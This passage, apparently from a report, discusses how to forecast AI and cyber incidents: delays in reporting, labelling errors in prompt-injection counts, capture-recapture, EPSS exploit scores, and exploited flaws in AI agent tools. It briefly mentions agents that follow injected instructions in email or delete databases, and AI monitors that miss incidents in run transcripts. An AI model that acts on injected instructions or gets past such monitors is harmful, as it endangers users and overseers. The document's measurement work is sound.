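Incident counts for recent periods are initially too low because some records arrive late. Suppose a database has 180 records for last year and 120 for this year, an apparent fall of a third. If earlier years were typically 60 per cent complete at this stage, this year's count would eventually reach 120 ÷ 0.6 = 200, which is a rise. Estimating the present in this way is called nowcasting. In the May 2026 talk to NIST, McGregor described it as possible but "super hard".

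The 60 per cent figure is based on past data, so it may not fit this year. If people now report faster and the year's count is already 75 per cent complete, the true total is 160, and the apparent fall is real. Delays also differ between subjects. In the AIID, the average delay was 170 days for self-driving cars, while the median delay for deepfakes since 2021 was one day. A correction based on the whole database would not suit either subject. Reports of agent incidents may take even longer when companies find the incidents by searching old transcripts.

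Wrong labels distort trends as well as totals. Suppose a database has 1,000 records for each year, and a labeller marks the prompt injections. The labeller finds 70 per cent of the real prompt injections (the sensitivity) and correctly leaves out 97 per cent of the other records (the specificity).

| True share of prompt injections | Real ones labelled | Others labelled by mistake | Total labelled |
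|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 of 100 | 27 of 900 | 97 |
| 20% | 140 of 200 | 24 of 800 | 164 |

The first total is almost exactly right only because the missed cases and the false ones nearly cancel out. When the true number doubles, the labelled number rises by only 69 per cent.

The counts can be corrected if the error rates are known. A 3 per cent false-label rate would produce 30 labels if none of the 1,000 records were real injections. Subtracting 30 from each total and dividing by 0.67 (0.70 minus 0.03) gives corrected counts of 100 and 200. But the correction fails if the error rates change. If a new automatic labeller had a specificity of 92 per cent, the first year's records would yield 142 labels instead of 97, and attacks would appear to have risen by nearly half. Auditors would have to recheck a sample whenever the labelling method changed, much as Nong and colleagues did for weakness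 labels in the NVD.

The third fault affects estimates of how many incidents are missing from every database. Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the size of animal populations they can't count directly, and it can be applied to lists of incidents. Suppose one database lists 200 incidents and another lists 150, with 60 on both lists. The second database therefore contains 30 per cent of the first one's incidents. If it also contains 30 per cent of all incidents, the total is 150 ÷ 0.3 = 500 incidents.

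That reasoning requires the two databases to find incidents independently. Suppose there were 2,000 incidents, of which newspapers covered 500, and both databases rely on newspapers. If the first includes 40 per cent of the covered incidents and the second 30 per cent, they will have 200 and 150 entries, with about 60 in common. The method again gives 500, which is the number of incidents that newspapers covered, and misses the other 1,500.

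The estimate could also be too high if one database collected mainly researchers' findings and the other mainly accidents, because the two would then have few entries in common.

### EPSS: a forecast with a deadline

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), published by FIRST, has a much clearer target. Every day, for each published CVE record, it estimates the probability that someone will observe attempts to exploit the flaw within the next 30 days. Its inputs include the vendor, the flaw's age, words in the description, online mentions and whether exploit code is public, according to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025).

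A forecast like this can be checked after 30 days, and it covers flaws whether or not anyone attacks them. The AIID has no equivalent list of agent runs in which nothing went wrong.

EPSS also has outcome data that the public doesn't. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), which describes the third version, explains that companies share private data so that the resulting scores can be public. By the fourth version, in March 2025, these sources showed attackers exploiting about 12,000 different flaws a month. *EPSS Exploration Of Exploits* compares more than three years of daily predictions with what happened in the 30 days after each one.

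Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares EPSS with the common rule of fixing every flaw that has a CVSS score of 7 or more.

| | CVSS 7 or more | EPSS, at similar coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all flaws a team has to fix | 50.7% | 6% |
| Share of those that attackers exploited | 6% | 47% |
| Share of exploited flaws covered | 74.6% | About the same |

A fifth version followed in June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the new version scored 0.633, compared with 0.514 for the fourth version on the same data. A random guess would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. Empirical Security develops EPSS and sells support for it. Outsiders can't repeat these calculations because FIRST doesn't share the underlying data or code.

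But they can test the scores against a public outcome. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) reconstructed the scores of CVE records from March to December 2025 as they stood 30 days after each record was published, because a score from months later may already reflect the attacks it is supposed to predict. To model a team with time to examine only the top 5 per cent, they counted how many of the flaws that CISA added to its KEV catalogue over the next 180 days were in that group.

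EPSS caught 16 of 40. CVSS caught 5, or at most 9 if ties between flaws with the same score were broken differently. A random 5 per cent would have caught about two. For records from the first three months of 2026, EPSS caught 3 of 11 and CVSS caught 4, though CVSS could have caught anywhere from 1 to 5 depending on how ties were broken. Eleven cases are too few to show that EPSS got worse.

This is a harder test than the company's own, because it leaves out flaws already in the catalogue. Martinuz and Ceravolo also used a longer period and a narrower outcome than EPSS is designed to predict. A flaw that never enters the KEV catalogue may still have been exploited. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, which runs vulnerable machines as decoys, saw attacks on 61 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. CISA had listed only 12 of them.

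One flaw in the 2025 group was in n8n, a program for automating work and building AI agents. EPSS gave the flaw a 3.5 per cent probability of exploitation one week after publication and 64 per cent after 30 days. CISA added it to the catalogue on 11 March 2026, 82 days after publication.

EPSS can therefore help a company if the agent software it runs has CVE records. It gives no forecast for the Comment and Control flaws, which had no CVE numbers when they became public. It also predicts exploitation attempts, not damage, so a flaw the vendor has already fixed, such as EchoLeak, can still have a fairly high score.

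### Breach forecasts that count the companies without a breach

Cyentia, a security research company, forecasts how likely a company is to have a security incident in the next year. According to its methodology, it counts the incidents at each company over many overlapping 12-month periods, using the number of companies as the denominator. It fits a model that accounts for differences in industry and company size.

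Cyentia's *IRIS 2025* (2026) reports that the number of significant incidents rose by 650 per cent over 15 years, to about 3,000 a quarter. A given organisation's yearly probability of having one rose much less, to almost four times its 2008 level. The two periods aren't identical, but anyone who used the count alone would overstate how much the risk to a typical organisation had grown.

Cyentia has also published tests of its past forecasts, which few forecasters do. *Backtesting Incident Frequency Forecasts* fits the model to data ending in 2021, 2022 and 2023, and compares each forecast with what happened the following year. All three outcomes fell inside the model's range. The 2021 forecast was the best. The 2022 forecast predicted a rise but underestimated how steep it would be, and the 2023 forecast caught up with the growth when that growth may already have been levelling off.

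Forecasts based on recent trends often do well while the trend lasts but are late to pick up turning points, when a warning would be most useful. Counts that stay inside the forecast range are also weak evidence of a good forecast if the range is wide, and Cyentia's short account doesn't give the widths.

Dividing by the number of companies doesn't correct for changes in disclosure. Cyentia counts publicly reported or discovered incidents, so a new disclosure law could raise its estimated probability of an incident even if the number of break-ins stayed the same. For agents, the number of companies is also a poor measure of exposure, because one company may run ten agents and another ten million.

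### Exploited flaws in AI products

Attackers exploit flaws in AI products, but the published figures don't yet give a reliable rate. The clearest evidence comes from VulnCheck's decoys. VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws, which is broader than CISA's, includes 28 in AI systems, and the company saw attacks on ten of them first-hand. Attackers used two flaws in Langflow, a tool for building agents, to get in, steal login details and install software that mines cryptocurrency. Neither flaw was on CISA's list at the time.

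A quotable figure from another security company, Expel, is much weaker. Expel puts "actual AI exploitation risk" at 4.2 per cent and mentions more than 1,250 CVE records from 50 vendors, but the percentage comes from 33 flaws out of about 770 in ten tools. Expel selected those 33, counting exactly three for each of nine tools and six for Langflow. The evidence of exploitation also varies from flaw to flaw. Expel accepts demonstration code and high EPSS scores as signs of exploitation, but demonstration code shows only that an attack is possible, and an EPSS score is a prediction. Using these data to test EPSS would therefore partly compare EPSS with itself.

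The number of AI-related flaws in CISA's catalogue depends on which products are considered AI. Expel lists eleven as of August 2026. Its list includes a flaw in Trivy, a security scanner, but leaves out the n8n flaw, which CISA had added in March, even though Expel includes n8n among its AI tools.

The denominator is just as unsettled. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counts 6,086 AI-related CVE records from 2018 to 2025. Dividing VulnCheck's 28 flaws by that total gives 0.5 per cent, while dividing them by Expel's 1,250 gives 2.2 per cent. Neither is a proper rate, because the counts cover different periods and are based on different definitions, but the comparison shows how much the result depends on the denominator.

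Across CVE records of all kinds, VulnCheck added 1.4 exploited flaws per 100 new records in the first half of 2026, down from 2.7 in late 2023. Exploited flaws still rose by 10 per cent from the previous six months, but new records rose by 45 per cent, so the lower ratio doesn't mean that attackers are losing interest. Garrity also warns that evidence of exploitation often appears long after publication, so the number of recent flaws known to be exploited will keep growing.

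Most of the AI-related flaws in CISA's catalogue are familiar software mistakes, such as missing authentication in Langflow and database injection in LiteLLM, which connects programs to AI models. These flaws are good evidence that attackers target the servers around agents, but little evidence of how often an agent follows instructions in a stranger's email.

### What voluntary and legally required reports can support

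Aviation and ordinary computer security have faced these limits for longer. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and combines reports of the same event into one incident. As Kumar and colleagues note, NASA says the reports can't be used to estimate how often something happens overall or whether it follows a stable trend. The number of reports depends on how many people choose to report.

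Pilots' incident reports are useful even when they don't show how often a problem occurs. If three pilots describe misreading the same runway sign, the airport can replace the sign without knowing how many others misread it. Counting reliable reports, with duplicates removed, also gives a minimum number of events. A database of AI agent incidents can likewise be used to learn how failures happen and to establish a minimum number of them.

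The VERIS Community Database collects publicly disclosed security breaches and describes them using a shared vocabulary. Its maintainers warn that disclosure laws skew what it contains. Suppose hospitals and factories each have 100 breaches, but the law makes hospitals disclose 90 while factories disclose 10. The database would make hospitals look nine times as vulnerable. Comparing the causes of hospital breaches while the law stays the same would be much fairer, though still imperfect if hospitals recognise some causes more easily than others.

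Reporting laws for AI will have similar effects. Forecasters should treat the date a law takes effect as a break in the series and not draw one trend line across it. If a law covers only the largest developers, their share of the public record may rise simply because smaller companies don't have to report incidents.

### What each kind of forecast needs

| Forecast | Data needed | How to check it | What exists |
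|---|---|---|---|
| New database records | Event dates, entry dates, stable rules and old copies of the database | Forecast from an old copy and compare with later counts | Weekly copies of the AIID, but no tested correction for delays |
| Exploitation of known flaws | A list of all the flaws, attacked or not, and sightings of attacks from several sources | Score every prediction at its deadline | EPSS, for flaws with CVE numbers |
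| Harm per agent run | The number of runs and a random sample checked for harm | Repeat the sample and test how many incidents the checkers miss | Isolated figures from a few companies |

Forecasting new records is the easiest of the three and is modestly useful. The AIID's editors could use it to plan for the number of submissions they will have to review. They would need to test the forecast on the database as it stood on the day of the forecast, since today's copy includes late entries that a forecaster wouldn't have had. They should also record when the rules or the staff change.

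EPSS forecasts the exploitation of flaws that have CVE records. A similar forecast for agent flaws would first require a list of those flaws, including the ones in hosted agents. Observations of attacks would have to come from different sources than the list, because otherwise the flaws that get the most attention would look the most exploited.

McGregor calls harm per run the "miles traveled" question, and it is the hardest for outsiders to answer. A run is also a less stable unit than a mile. If agents start working ten hours at a time instead of one, the risk per run could rise while the risk per hour falls, so companies would need to publish how long runs last and what the agents were allowed to do. Severity also needs its own figures, because otherwise a deleted test file would count the same as a deleted company database.

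The sample would have to be large. If checkers examine 300,000 randomly chosen runs and find no incident, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 10 per million. If the true rate fell from 20 to 10 per million, as in the invented example, a company that checked a million runs each year would expect to find about 20 incidents in the year before the fall and 10 in the year after. Even if the rate hadn't changed, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

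No company could read that many transcripts by hand, so AI monitors would do most of the checking, and they miss some incidents. The company could measure how often by hiding, say, 100 known incidents in the sample. If the monitors found 70, it could estimate that they detect about 70 per cent of incidents and adjust the total, provided the hidden incidents were as hard to spot as real ones.

Such a company could publish its number of runs, the sample size, the number of incidents found and the share of hidden incidents detected without releasing any transcripts. Where such figures don't exist, Mengesha and colleagues suggest asking experts for a plausible range, and giving no estimate if the highest value is more than a hundred times the lowest.
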